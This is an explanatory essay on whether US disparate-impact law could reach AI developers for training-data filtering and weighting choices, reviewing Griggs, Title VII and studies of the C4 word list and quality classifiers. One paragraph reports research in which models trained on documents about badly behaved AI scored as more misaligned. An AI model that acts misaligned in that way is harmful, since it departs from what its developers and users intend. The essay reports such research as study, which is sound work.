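# Disparate-Impact Liability for Choices Made in Curating AI Training Data

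## Training data choices and the law of unintended discrimination

Under the disparate-impact doctrine in United States discrimination law, a neutral practice can be unlawful if it harms a protected group without a good enough reason, even if nobody meant any harm. The Supreme Court first applied the doctrine to a power company's diploma and test requirements, and most of the case law concerns employers, landlords and lenders. A newer question is whether it also applies to companies that train AI models. A language model learns from text, and its developer (whoever trains the model, or adapts it by further training) curates the training data by deciding which texts to include and how much weight to give each one. If these decisions lead a model to rank one group's job applications lower, whether the developer is liable depends partly on how developers prepare data and partly on what a plaintiff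 has to prove.

### How developers prepare training data

Developers start by collecting text, most of it from web pages that automated programs copy by the billion, and add code, books and academic papers. *OPEN-1B* (2026), a detailed public record of one training run, describes a mix of about 450 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), roughly 80% of them from the web. The team used ready-made collections and relied on filters that other groups had already run on them, rather than cleaning the text itself. A plaintiff may therefore challenge a filter that the company training the model took from someone else.

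The next step is deduplication, the removal of repeated text. Too many copies harm a model's performance and make it more likely to memorise passages, according to *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), which describes a large collection of public-domain and openly licensed text. The usual method, MinHash, reduces each document to a short fingerprint so a computer can find near-copies without comparing every pair in full. Deduplication is mostly routine cleanup, but it also affects how much a text counts in training. *OPEN-1B* left the overlap between two of its web sources in place, so a page that appears in both can count twice.

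Filtering means removing documents using a rule, a word list or a classifier. *Towards Next-Generation LLM Training* (2026) describes the simplest version, in which each document gets a score of 1 or 0 and is kept or removed accordingly. A word list, about the crudest kind of rule, removes every page that contains a listed word. A classifier is a small program that learns from examples of wanted and unwanted text and then scores everything else. In *L20-Edu-135M* (2026), a study of a very small model, the filters kept 2,961,947 of 9,653,444 records, or about 31%. They removed records for low quality scores, repeated lines, too many digits and several other reasons. The researchers did not credit any single filter with improving the model, because they had not trained a matching model without it. Researchers use that comparison, called an ablation, to find out how a filter affects a model's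 behaviour.

Developers then weight the remaining data, making some sources count more than others, usually by sampling them more often. *OPEN-1B* set each source's share mechanically, in proportion to its size on disk. The *Ruyi2 Technical Report* (2026) describes deliberately increasing the model's exposure to data that the developers considered "high-value".

All of this is used in the first, large-scale stage of training. Post-training then uses much smaller datasets, such as sample requests with good answers or pairs of answers with the better one marked, to shape how the model behaves. Someone has to write the answers and decide what counts as better.

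Some curation steps serve only a technical need. For example, the Common Pile's developers stripped page numbers out of scanned books, a nearly neutral decision. Other steps involve a value choice, meaning a judgment about what is good, acceptable or important. That choice can be hard to see from outside because it is part of an ordinary engineering step.

*Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) describes a project to build Portuguese language models. The developers wanted to filter web text for educational quality and toxicity, so they had an existing model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, grade a set of documents on both. To limit cost, they then trained lightweight classifiers to reproduce the grades across the whole collection. Deciding what counts as toxic requires judgment, and the developers left most of that judgment to a model that another company had trained.

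Quality classifiers raise the same issue in a milder form. For *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026), researchers labelled 5,000 Chinese samples by hand as part of building such a classifier. The labels determine what "quality" means for every document the classifier later scores, and two careful teams could label the same samples differently. *The Common Pile v0.1* acknowledges this, describing the aim of cleaning as high-quality text "under some notion of quality".

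The Common Pile's filter for scanning errors is a less obvious case. It removes documents whose words are too improbable, judged by how often each word occurs in a large reference collection. The filter removes garbled scans, as intended, but it could also remove a page in a dialect with its own spellings if the reference collection contains little of that dialect and the threshold is strict. Only measurement would show whether this happens in practice. Whoever sets the threshold is also deciding, perhaps without noticing, how much unusual English to lose to get cleaner text.

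### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

American law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait such as race or sex. The UNC School of Government's *Anti-Discrimination Law Under the Second Trump Administration, Part 2* (2025) gives the example of an employer who dislikes having women in the workplace and so hires a man. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral practice causes unjustified harm to a protected group, whatever the intent. The Congressional Research Service's *What Is Disparate-Impact Discrimination?* (2025) gives the example of a stockroom owner who hires only people at least six feet tall, which excludes far more women than men.

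The Constitution forbids only intentional discrimination, so a claim about unintended effects must rest on a statute. Most such claims are modeled on Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the federal law on employment discrimination. As first enacted, Title VII did not spell out whether "discriminate" covered unintended effects, a question the Supreme Court settled in 1971.

The Supreme Court case *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971) arose at a North Carolina power station with 95 employees, 14 of them Black. Before Title VII took effect, the company had openly kept Black workers in its Labor department, where the best-paid job paid less than the worst-paid job in any other department. In 1955 it began to require a high school diploma for the better departments. On July 2, 1965, the day Title VII took effect, it added two aptitude tests for new employees, with pass marks near the national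 median for high school graduates.

Both requirements applied to everyone, and the lower courts found no intent to discriminate in them, but their effects were very unequal. Census figures from 1960 showed that 34% of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. In another case, 58% of white test-takers and 6% of Black test-takers had passed a battery that included the same two tests. The company had never studied whether either requirement predicted good work. A vice president testified that the company thought the requirements would generally raise the quality of the workforce. White employees without diplomas who were hired before the rule were performing well and winning promotions.

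The Court ruled for the workers with no dissent. Chief Justice Burger wrote that Title VII also forbids "practices that are fair in form, but discriminatory in operation". A requirement that holds back a minority group and is unrelated to ability to do the job is unlawful even if the employer meant well, and the employer must show that the requirement is related to the job. Employers may still test applicants, as long as the test measures "the person for the job and not the person in the abstract".

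Eighteen years later, the Supreme Court partly retreated from *Griggs* in *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), a dispute over jobs at Alaskan salmon canneries. It held that an employer had only to produce some evidence of a business justification, while the burden of persuading the court stayed with the workers. In the *Civil Rights Act of 1991*, Congress found that *Wards Cove* had weakened civil rights protections and set out to restore the concepts of "business necessity" and "job related" from *Griggs* and the other decisions before *Wards Cove*. It also wrote the disparate-impact test into Title VII.

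### The three-step test

The current wording of the test is in section 703(k) of the statute. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces the statute, reproduces the text in *Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964*. The test depends on the word "demonstrates", which Congress defined to mean both producing evidence and persuading the court.

The plaintiff must first demonstrate that the employer uses "a particular employment practice that causes a disparate impact". The plaintiff must show this separately for each challenged practice, and a gap between groups in the final result is not enough on its own. But if the plaintiff shows that the parts of a decision process cannot be separated for analysis, the court may treat the process as a single practice.

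The gap must also be large enough to matter. EEOC regulations use a rule of thumb based on the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. A ratio under 80% generally counts as a substantial effect. The ratios in *Griggs* were far lower, at about 35% (12 divided by 34) and 10% (6 divided by 58). They were also rough, since the diploma figures described the men of a whole state. Courts have since become stricter. Chiraag Bains, a civil rights lawyer who defends the doctrine in a report for the Leadership Conference's Center for Civil Rights and Technology, notes that the comparison must now be with people who were qualified and available for the job. The disparity must also be statistically significant, which typically means that chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time.

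If the plaintiff succeeds at the first step, the burden shifts to the employer to demonstrate that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". The strictness of this standard is disputed. The employer does not have to meet it if it shows that the practice did not cause the disparity.

An employer who succeeds at the second step can still lose at the third, where the burden returns to the plaintiff to identify a less discriminatory alternative and show that the employer refuses to adopt it. The alternative must be an available practice that would serve the same need with less unequal effects. In the stockroom, the owner might prove that workers have to reach the top shelves, and the applicants might answer that workers could reach them with step stools. Congress tied this step to the law as it stood on June 4, 1989, the day before the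 Court decided *Wards Cove*.

The Congressional Research Service observes that plaintiffs find disparate-impact cases hard to win. Those who win recover less than they would in a case about intentional discrimination, because Title VII does not allow the same damages.

The federal executive now reads the test much more narrowly. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (June 2026), an opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on law, interprets the statute as reaching only practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. Under this interpretation, an employer need show only that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. The law professors Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson have replied that the opinion misdescribes how the test works and misreads the statute, according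 to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026). The opinion does not bind the courts, but if they adopted it, most claims about training data would fail because almost any filter rationally serves some business purpose.

### An invented case and the argument for liability

Suppose a company trains a model for general use rather than for a particular decision. It does not want the model to produce obscenities, so it makes a list of offensive words and removes every web page that contains any of them. Speakers of a certain dialect, nearly all of whom belong to one racial group, use several of these words in ordinary conversation. The filter therefore removes much of the text in their dialect, though the company neither intends nor notices this.

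Later, an employer ranks job applicants with a tool built on the model. This makes the employer a deployer, the term for anyone who uses a model to make or inform decisions about people. The tool scores written answers and tends to give applicants from the group lower scores. The employer interviews 30 of every 100 other applicants but 18 of every 100 from the group, so the impact ratio is 18 divided by 30, or 60%.

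This looks much like *Griggs*, with a neutral rule, unequal results and no proof of bad intent. But Duke Power chose its requirements and applied them to its own workers, whereas here one company chose the filter and another made the hiring decisions. The filter removed web pages, not applications, perhaps years earlier and for reasons unconnected with hiring. Most of the difficulty in holding the developer liable comes from how far removed the filtering was from the hiring decisions.

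The argument for liability needs five premises:

1. The curation choice changes decisions about people.
2. A law in force covers those decisions and forbids unintended discriminatory effects in them.
3. The developer is a proper defendant under that law.
4. The choice is an identifiable practice, and it causes the disparity.
5. Either the choice lacks sufficient justification, or there is a less discriminatory alternative that the developer has refused.

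If all five hold, the developer is liable. If any one fails, so does the claim against the developer, though the applicants may still have a good claim against the employer.

Premises 1 and 4 both concern causation, but they require proof of different things. Even if researchers showed in the laboratory that word-list filters change how models rank people, the applicants would still have to show that this filter produced this gap at this employer, after the model had gone through post-training and somebody had built a ranking tool on top of it.

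The third premise is a problem for a plaintiff under Title VII, which imposes duties on employers, employment agencies, labor organizations and those who run training programs for workers. The statute defines "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. A developer that doesn't know who the applicants are must fit one of these descriptions, or the plaintiff must sue under another statute.

Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) address the alternative in the fifth premise. In *Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, they argue that when a predictive model has a disparate impact, an equally accurate model with less disparate impact almost always exists. Each choice a developer makes while building a model rules out some of these alternatives, and the developer is unlikely to find a fairer one without looking for it. Applicants have neither the data nor the computing power to look, so Black and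 colleagues want the law to require those who develop and deploy such models to search. Their argument concerns models that predict a particular outcome, such as whether a borrower will default. Extending it to a general-purpose model is a further step, because the developer does not know what decisions the model will inform.

As of early December 2026, no court is known to have decided a claim against the developer of a general-purpose model on this ground. The nearest litigation concerns Workday, which sells human-resources software. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reported in June that the company must face claims under California law that its AI-powered product weeded out job applicants at other companies. But Workday's product is made for hiring, so the company is much closer to the decision than the developer in the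 invented case. Reuters' *Meta employees' lawsuit shows that if AI fires you...* (2026) describes a suit against Meta, which does train general-purpose models, over layoffs in which it allegedly relied on discriminatory AI tools. The workers in that case, however, are suing Meta as their employer.

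## What filtering and weighting do to a model

The argument for liability begins with the premise that a curation choice changes decisions about people. A filter does this if it removes more of some groups' text than of others' and a model trained on the remainder treats people differently as a result. Researchers have mostly studied these two effects separately. They measure what a filter removes by running it over a collection of text and counting. Measuring the effect on a model requires training models on both the filtered and unfiltered data. That costs far more, so there are fewer such studies, and their models are small by commercial standards.

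### What one word list removed

The word list in the invented case closely resembles one used to build C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, a collection of English web text that developers have used to train T5 and other well-known models. Its creators started from the April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and dropped every page containing any word on a public "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words". The list originally kept such words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions. It contains slurs and obscenities, but also the word "sex".

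*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared C4 with a version cleaned in every way except by the word list. The list removed about 8% of pages (30 million of 395 million) but 21% of tokens (42 billion of 198 billion). So the removed pages were, on average, more than three times as long as those that stayed; a longer page has more chances to contain a listed word.

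Most of the removed text was not pornography. The researchers grouped a random 100,000 of the removed pages into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, holding 31% of the pages, were largely sexual, and others dealt with medicine, science, law or politics. Pages that mentioned sexual orientation were more likely to be removed than pages that mentioned a race or ethnicity, and some of them discussed topics such as same-sex marriage without being sexually explicit.

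Dodge and colleagues compared dialects using a statistical model that other researchers had built from 60 million geolocated tweets and census data on race and ethnicity. The model assigned each page to its most likely dialect.

| Likeliest dialect of the page | Share of pages the word list removed |
|---|---|
| African American English | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |
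| Other | 7.2% |

The filter passed 58% of the pages in the African American English group and 93.8% of those in the white-aligned group, so a filter with no reference to race can have very unequal effects on text associated with different races. The impact ratio is about 62%, well under the 80% rule of thumb used for job applicants. The comparison with applicants is only an analogy, because the law protects people, not pages.

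The 42% figure is uncertain because the dialect classifier makes many mistakes. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) asked three native speakers of African American English to read C4 pages that the same classifier had assigned to the dialect. The readers found features of the dialect in 44.7% of the texts with a classifier probability between 50% and 60%, but in only 23% of those with a probability of 90% or more. Many of the mislabelled pages were lists of search terms or names of rappers. The 42% is a removal rate for a mixed group of pages, most of which may not be in the dialect, and the rate for ordinary writing in the dialect could be higher or lower.

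The evidence for the direction of the effect is better. Deas and colleagues also ran a separate program that detects 17 grammatical constructions, such as the habitual "be" in "He be driving". Every construction the program detected became less frequent after filtering with the word list.

By their counts, pages that the classifier assigned to African American English made up 0.11% of the collection before the word list was applied and 0.07% after, so the dialect would have been almost as scarce without the list. Deas and colleagues suggest that the choice of sources may matter more than the filters, since everyday speech in the dialect seldom appears on the web pages that developers collect. A plaintiff who challenges the filter may therefore be challenging a smaller cause of the dialect's scarcity than the choice of sources.

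The same list still produces uneven results on newer text. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) applied it and three other filters to sentences from a 2024 snapshot of Common Crawl. Among sentences flagged by at least one of the four filters, the C4 list flagged 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. The comparison leaves out sentences that passed all four filters, so these are not shares of all such mentions. A different list, mainly of racist and misogynist slurs, flagged 3.5% of the transgender mentions and 5.7% of the cisgender mentions. Because the two lists contain different words, the group that loses more text depends on which list a developer picks.

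Stranisci and colleagues then had two linguistics students read 500 sentences and weigh the harm of keeping each one against the harm of removing it. The students would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged. The researchers had oversampled sentences on which automated systems disagreed, so this figure isn't an error rate for ordinary use. It does suggest that hard cases are numerous and that people who think about the trade-off often favor keeping the text.

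### How a quality classifier decides

Anyone can read a word list and object to an entry. A quality classifier is harder to inspect because it learns its standard from examples. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the classifier that OpenAI had described for its 2020 model, GPT-3, and tested which kinds of text it scores highly.

Building one takes two piles of text. The first pile holds reference texts that the developer considers good. In this case they were Wikipedia, books, and web pages from popular Reddit posts, with 80 million words of each. The other pile held 240 million words from ordinary Common Crawl pages. A standard statistical method, logistic regression, then learns a weight for each word and each pair of adjacent words. The weight is positive if the word is more typical of the reference pile and negative if it is more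 typical of the other. To score a new page, the classifier multiplies each weight w by x, a measure of how much the page uses that word or pair, adds the results to a constant b, and converts the total s into a number between 0 and 1:

s = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …  and  score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

The rebuilt classifier could tell the two sets of text apart with 91.7% accuracy. A high score means that a page resembles the reference texts. Nothing in the procedure measures whether the page is true, clear or useful, so the value choice lies in picking the reference texts. The Reddit portion of those texts, for instance, imitates a collection of pages whose links had received at least three upvotes. Reddit users' tastes therefore became part of the definition of quality. In 2016, 71% of those users were men and 59% were between 18 and 29.

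Gururangan and colleagues compared the classifier's scores with other measures of quality and found little agreement. News articles from factually unreliable outlets scored about as well as articles from reliable ones. Among 12,100 essays from an English-language exam, the graders' marks correlated only weakly with the classifier's scores (0.12). The scores differed greatly by essay question, averaging 0.74 for essays about whether advertisements exaggerate and 0.05 for essays about whether to travel in a guided group. The classifier apparently responded to subject matter and style, and responded little to how well a text was written.

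The main test used articles from American high school newspapers, so the type of writing stayed roughly constant while the communities varied. In a regression covering 968 schools, articles scored higher if the school was large or in an urban, educated or wealthy area. Each effect was modest. Going from a completely urban county to a completely rural one lowered the average score by about 7 percentage points, and doubling local home values raised it by 1. Together, the factors explained only 14% of the variation between schools.

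The result in the paper's appendix matters more for a discrimination claim. When the researchers added the racial makeup of each school, the shares of Black and Hispanic students had no statistically significant association with the score, while the share of Asian students had a positive one. Controls for home values and education could hide part of a racial difference, because wealth and schooling are unequal between racial groups. Even so, the study is evidence of a preference for text from richer and more urban places, and wealth and urban residence are not protected traits under Title VII.

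In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) extended this kind of test to ten filters and 10.3 million websites. They extracted occupations and locations from the "about" pages of people and organisations, then ran the filters on another page from each site. For the classifiers, they simulated discarding roughly the lowest-scoring tenth of pages. A filter that ignored occupation would remove about 10% of each occupation's pages. The classifier modelled on GPT-3's reference texts removed 33% of pages from home inspectors' sites and 24% from realtors'. Pages from the sites of news correspondents and game developers were among the most likely to score near the top.

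Lucy and colleagues concluded that such classifiers act partly as topic filters. Pages from people in less prestigious occupations scored slightly lower, and the relationship was statistically significant. The researchers had expected organisations, with their editors and professional copy, to do better than individuals, but nearly every filter favoured individuals.

Geography is closer to a protected trait. Some of the ten filters only check whether a page is in English. One of them, CLD2, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page associated with Eastern Asia as one associated with Northern Europe. It sometimes misclassified English pages full of Asian names and places as non-English, and many of the pages were partly in another language. All of the language filters scored Asian pages lower even after the researchers controlled for topic and length. Title VII forbids discrimination by national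 origin, but a website's location is at best a rough guide to its author's origin. Lucy and colleagues did not measure race or gender because people rarely state them on such pages and guessing would have introduced errors.

Deas and colleagues tested newer filters on dialect. They compared the average scores that 16 automated filters gave to pages labelled African American English and pages labelled white-aligned. Thirteen of the 16 scored the African American English pages less favorably, though I would not rely on the exact count.

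The researchers picked the pages with the same error-prone dialect classifier, using those it gave a probability of 80% or more. Native speakers had found the dialect in fewer than a third of the C4 texts in that range. The white-aligned pages were also about 50% longer, and Lucy and colleagues found that length by itself raises most quality scores.

### Whether different data makes a different model

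Counting the pages a filter removes doesn't show how their removal affects the model. Dodge and colleagues faced this limit when they examined a question-answering model whose training data included C4. Given pairs of ethnicities and asked which one fitted a flattering or unflattering description, the model tended to favour "Jewish" over "Arab". Positive words also made up a larger share of the emotionally loaded words near "Jewish" (73.2%) than near "Arab" (65.7%) in C4. The match is suggestive, but establishing a causal link would require an ablation, and the researchers said they had not established that link.

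*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) reports the largest set of ablations published as of 2023. The team trained 28 models, each with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and varied the age, filtering or sources of the data. One filter was the C4 word list. Others used a quality classifier from Google's PaLM model, or Perspective, a service that scores text for toxicity, such as profanity, insults and threats.

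The researchers then measured how often each model produced toxic text by giving it the beginnings of passages, some about gender, race or religion, and having Perspective score the continuations. They measured how well each model recognised toxic text by training them all further on the same labelled examples and testing them on new ones. The table gives average changes relative to a model trained on unfiltered C4.

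| Filter applied to C4 | Text kept | Toxic output | Recognition of toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 word list | 78.6% | −25.6% | −1.8% |
| Toxicity classifier, strictest setting | 60.8% | −52.1% | −5.2% |
| Reverse filter, removing the least toxic pages | 92.2% | +15.6% | +1.4% |
| Quality classifier, strictest setting | 45.6% | +9.6% | +1.8% |

The word list did roughly what its users wanted, reducing the share of toxic continuations on prompts about gender, race and religion from 3.9% to 2.3%. It also made the model slightly worse at recognising abuse, which matters if someone later builds a moderation tool on that model. The quality classifier made the model better at recognising abuse and at most question answering, but it also made the model's own output more toxic. One likely reason is that books score high on quality but contain a good deal of profanity and sex.

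Some of these numbers deserve less weight. In the toxicity-classifier rows, Perspective was used both to select text for removal and to score the resulting model, so some improvement was almost guaranteed. Gururangan and colleagues cite research in which Perspective's scores matched the attitudes of annotators who tend to see African American dialects as more toxic. A model might therefore score as less toxic just because it wrote less in those dialects. Small differences on a single test are also unreliable. On one of the four recognition tests, the unfiltered baseline scored 91.2 in one set of results and 93.1 in another.

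Longpre and colleagues also removed whole sources from the training data, which amounts to giving them a weight of zero. They used the Pile, a collection of web text, books, code, legal documents and academic papers. Removing the books, about 7% of the data, cut toxic output by 6.2%, while removing Wikipedia, about 2% of the data, raised it by 4.2%. A source's influence evidently depends on more than its size, so the effect of a weighting is hard to predict without training the model.

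Training data can shift a model's opinions as well as its tone. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) collected left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning text from news outlets and Reddit. They removed posts and articles that a classifier flagged as hateful, which left ordinary political writing, and continued training two older models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on the rest. They then scored each model's responses to 62 political statements on scales from −10 to 10. Left-leaning Reddit text moved RoBERTa's score on social issues from the conservative side (2.97) to the liberal side (−3.03). Most of the other shifts were small, and adding more partisan text or more training did not push the model to the extremes.

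Feng and colleagues went one step further than most and asked whether the shift affected a practical task. They trained the different versions of RoBERTa on identical examples of hate speech and compared how well each detected it. Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 88.75% for the version with left-leaning news and 88.34% for the version with right-leaning Reddit text. The results for particular targets differed more:

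| Target of the hate speech | Left-leaning news | Right-leaning Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Black people | 89.9 | 88.0 |
| LGBTQ+ people | 90.2 | 88.4 |
| White people | 86.2 | 86.9 |
| Men | 85.6 | 83.7 |

The researchers interpret this to mean that left-leaning models do better for minority groups and right-leaning models do better for dominant ones. The row for men does not fit that interpretation, and the gaps are only a point or two. Still, the experiment shows that an overall score can hide changes for particular groups, and that nontoxic text can cause those changes.

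Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) report a much larger effect in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on varying amounts of text about AI, and they call a model misaligned if it does not behave as people intend. Giving extra weight to machine-written documents about well-behaved AI reduced the models' misalignment scores from 45% to 9%. Extra documents about badly behaved AI raised the scores.

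This is the strongest evidence that a weighting decision can change a model's conduct, and it comes from the largest models in any of these experiments. It also raises the worry that text describing a group of people in a certain way might change how a model treats that group. But the experiment tested models trained on text about AI, so it doesn't show whether descriptions of women or immigrants have the same effect. That could depend on how much other text about them the model has seen.

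### What later training undoes

The experiments only partly support a developer who argues that post-training erases the effects of filtering and weighting before anyone uses the model. Tice and colleagues found that post-training weakened the effects of their documents without removing them. Feng and colleagues likewise found differences in hate-speech detection after every version of their model had trained on the same labelled examples.

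An experiment by Longpre and colleagues on the age of training data gives a rough comparison of the two stages. They trained models on web text from different years, trained them further on task examples from different years, and tested them on material from various dates. Each year of mismatch between the task examples and the test material lowered performance by about 2.8 points on average, compared with about 0.4 points for each year of mismatch in the web text. The age of the task examples therefore mattered about seven times as much, but the effect of the web text persisted even when the task examples came from the right period. The experiment tested dates rather than social groups, so the ratio may be quite different for bias.

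It also matters whether the later training has anything to work with. *Deep Ignorance* reports

 a related result. That 2025 paper found that filtering the data for the first stage of training builds safeguards into open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain, and that these safeguards resist tampering. The aim there was safety, and an omission that is hard to reverse was the point. The same durability would be a drawback if a filter had left out a dialect by accident, although losing a body of knowledge and losing a way of speaking may not work alike.

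The cleanest data does not necessarily give the best starting point. Longpre and colleagues tested a reverse filter, which removed the least toxic pages and so left a higher proportion of abuse in the training data. The resulting model had the best results on all four recognition tests after the same further training as the others. It also produced the most toxic output of any C4 model in the toxicity experiments. A developer who expects to correct the model later might reasonably keep text that a developer with no such plan would remove. A court could not tell from the filter alone which developer had the fairer model.

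### Removed text, changed tone and changed decisions

Removing a group's text from the training data, making the model biased, and making it discriminate against the group are different effects, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others. People who argue about biased training data often infer each effect from the one before it.

The finding with the best support is that filters remove some groups' text at higher rates than others'. Researchers can observe this directly, without training a model, so the result does not depend on model size. Several teams have found it using different filters on collections of millions of pages. Some doubt remains about who wrote the removed text, because dialect labels are often wrong, school districts and website locations are indirect measures, and none of the studies could check the race of individual authors at scale.

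The evidence that data changes a model's tone or opinions is also good, because it comes from controlled experiments. The experiments on toxic output used models of 1.5 billion parameters, and those on misaligned conduct used models of 6.9 billion. The evidence on political opinions is weaker. RoBERTa is a 2019 model with at most about 355 million parameters, most of the shifts were small, and agreement with a list of statements is a crude measure of opinion. These changes need not affect a model's decisions about people, since a model can produce fewer insults and still rank applicants exactly as before.

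There is very little evidence that filtering or weighting changes a model's decisions about people. The closest result is from Feng and colleagues' work on hate speech, where a classification could determine whether a platform removes a post or leaves its target exposed to it. The differences were around two points, in a model far smaller than those now in commercial use. None of the ablations had a model choose among job applicants, borrowers or tenants. Audits of models that rank applicants cover such choices, but an audit of a finished model cannot by itself show that a filter caused a disparity.

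Even the direction of the effect on decisions is uncertain. Dodge and colleagues expected that models would perform poorly on text from and about minorities if developers removed such text from the training data. That is plausible, and it is the mechanism in the invented case: the model sees little of the dialect, understands it less well and scores it lower. But Deas and colleagues' readers judged that 24.5% of the dialect texts still in C4 reinforced stereotypes, and the share was higher in the version without the word list. Restoring the removed pages could give the model more practice with the dialect and more stereotypes about its speakers at the same time. (The readers disagreed so much about which texts were stereotyped that the percentage itself is soft.)

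An experiment could settle much of this by taking two models that differ only in whether the word list was used to filter their training data, giving both the same post-training, and having them score job applications with the same content in different dialects. Longpre and colleagues already trained such a pair on C4, but they tested it for toxicity and question answering. A result at 1.5 billion parameters might still not hold for larger models. In their experiment on the age of data, the age of the pretraining data had no clear effect on models with 20 million parameters but a clear effect on models with 1.5 billion, so larger models may be more sensitive to curation, at least in some respects. The developers of current commercial models are in the best position to test whether that trend continues up to the size of those models.

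## Which laws still forbid unintended discrimination

Even if an experiment showed that a word-list filter leads a model to rank applicants from one group lower, the applicants would still need a law that forbids the result. The United States has no general ban on unintended discrimination, only separate statutes for different kinds of decisions. Under some of these statutes, liability for unequal effects comes from the text itself. Under others, it depends on a Supreme Court interpretation or only on an agency's regulation. An agency can withdraw its own regulation without Congress's approval, and several federal agencies have done so since April 2025.

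### Five federal statutes

| Statute | Decisions it covers | Basis of liability for effects | Who may sue over effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title VII | Hiring, firing, pay, promotion and other employment decisions | Statutory text since 1991 | Workers and applicants, after filing a charge with the EEOC; the federal government |
| Age Discrimination in Employment Act | Employment decisions about people aged 40 or over | Supreme Court, 2005 | Workers, after filing a charge; the EEOC |
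| Fair Housing Act | Sale, rental and financing of homes | Supreme Court, 2015 | Anyone the practice harms; the federal government |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Any aspect of a credit transaction | A 1977 regulation and some lower courts | Credit applicants, if courts still allow it; federal regulators |
| Title VI | Programs that receive federal money | Agency regulations | Federal agencies only |

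Title VII gives plaintiffs the strongest basis for a disparate-impact claim because the test is in the statute's text. Only Congress can remove it, though courts can narrow it. The statute applies to employers with at least 15 employees and protects race, color, religion, sex and national origin. It does not exempt software. *Griggs* concerned race, but the Supreme Court applied the same framework to sex in *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977), as the National Women's Law Center's *OLC EEOC Opinion Explainer* (2026) notes. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026) argues that the test for any screening device, including a machine that scores résumés, is whether it measures what the job requires. Burrows chaired the EEOC when it began applying existing law to such tools.

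The Age Discrimination in Employment Act has no disparate-impact section, but the Supreme Court allowed such claims in *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005). The leading opinion relied on a clause about practices that "otherwise adversely affect his status as an employee". Two federal appeals courts have held that, because of the word "employee", the clause protects people who already work for the employer and not outside applicants, so an older applicant's claim may depend on which court hears it. Employers also have an easier defence than under Title VII, because they need only show that they relied on a reasonable factor other than age.

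The Fair Housing Act forbids a landlord or seller to refuse a home, or "otherwise make unavailable or deny" one, because of a protected trait. In *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), the Supreme Court held that these words refer to the consequences of an action rather than the intent behind it. The plaintiff must trace the disparity to a particular policy. The statute also covers home loans, so someone denied a mortgage can bring a claim without relying on the credit statute.

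For other loans, plaintiffs depend on the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which forbids creditors to "discriminate against any applicant" because of race, sex, age and several other traits. The Supreme Court has never decided whether this covers unintended effects. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act Creates Disparate-Impact Liability* (2026) traces the view that it does to a 1977 Federal Reserve Board regulation, which drew on the statute's legislative history. Some lower courts accepted that view, often on the same basis.

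Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 is the weakest of the five laws against unintended discrimination. It bars discrimination by race, color or national origin in any program that receives federal money, including most universities and many hospitals. The statute itself prohibits only intentional discrimination, and agencies added liability for discriminatory effects by regulation. Banks, Charles and colleagues explain in *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World* (2026) that *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) ended private suits over such effects under Title VI and left enforcement to the agencies. An applicant disadvantaged by a university's ranking tool must therefore persuade a federal agency to act.

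The Americans with Disabilities Act expressly forbids selection criteria that "screen out or tend to screen out" people with disabilities, and the Supreme Court has recognised disparate-impact claims under it.

### Decisions and opinions

All five statutes concern how someone treats a worker, tenant, borrower or participant in a funded program. None regulates the views expressed in a model's answers in general. A user who gets a slanted answer about immigration or gun control may be annoyed or misled but has not lost a job, a home or a loan. A developer who shifted a chatbot's answers by giving extra weight to newspapers of one political leaning therefore has no disparate-impact liability for the answers themselves.

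A ranking of applicants or tenants is different, because an employer or landlord acts on it. Coverage depends on how the output is used, not on its form. For example, a chatbot's comment that the writer of a paragraph seems careless is, in a private conversation, an opinion about some prose. If a recruiter pastes in an applicant's written answer and rejects the applicant because of that comment, it becomes part of a selection process that Title VII covers, even though nobody built the chatbot for hiring.

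Housing is a partial exception. The Fair Housing Act also forbids statements that indicate a preference based on a protected trait, provided they are about a particular sale or rental and not just housing policy. If a landlord's chatbot told callers that a building was best suited to members of one religion, the landlord could violate the Act through the chatbot's words alone.

Political opinion is not a protected trait under any of the five statutes. If a hiring tool marked down applicants for expressing conservative or progressive views, they would have no federal disparate-impact claim based on those views alone. They might have one if the penalty fell mostly on members of one religion, race or sex, but they would have to show that disparity. A value choice in curation is therefore open to challenge only when it affects a decision the statutes cover and its effects differ by a protected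 trait.

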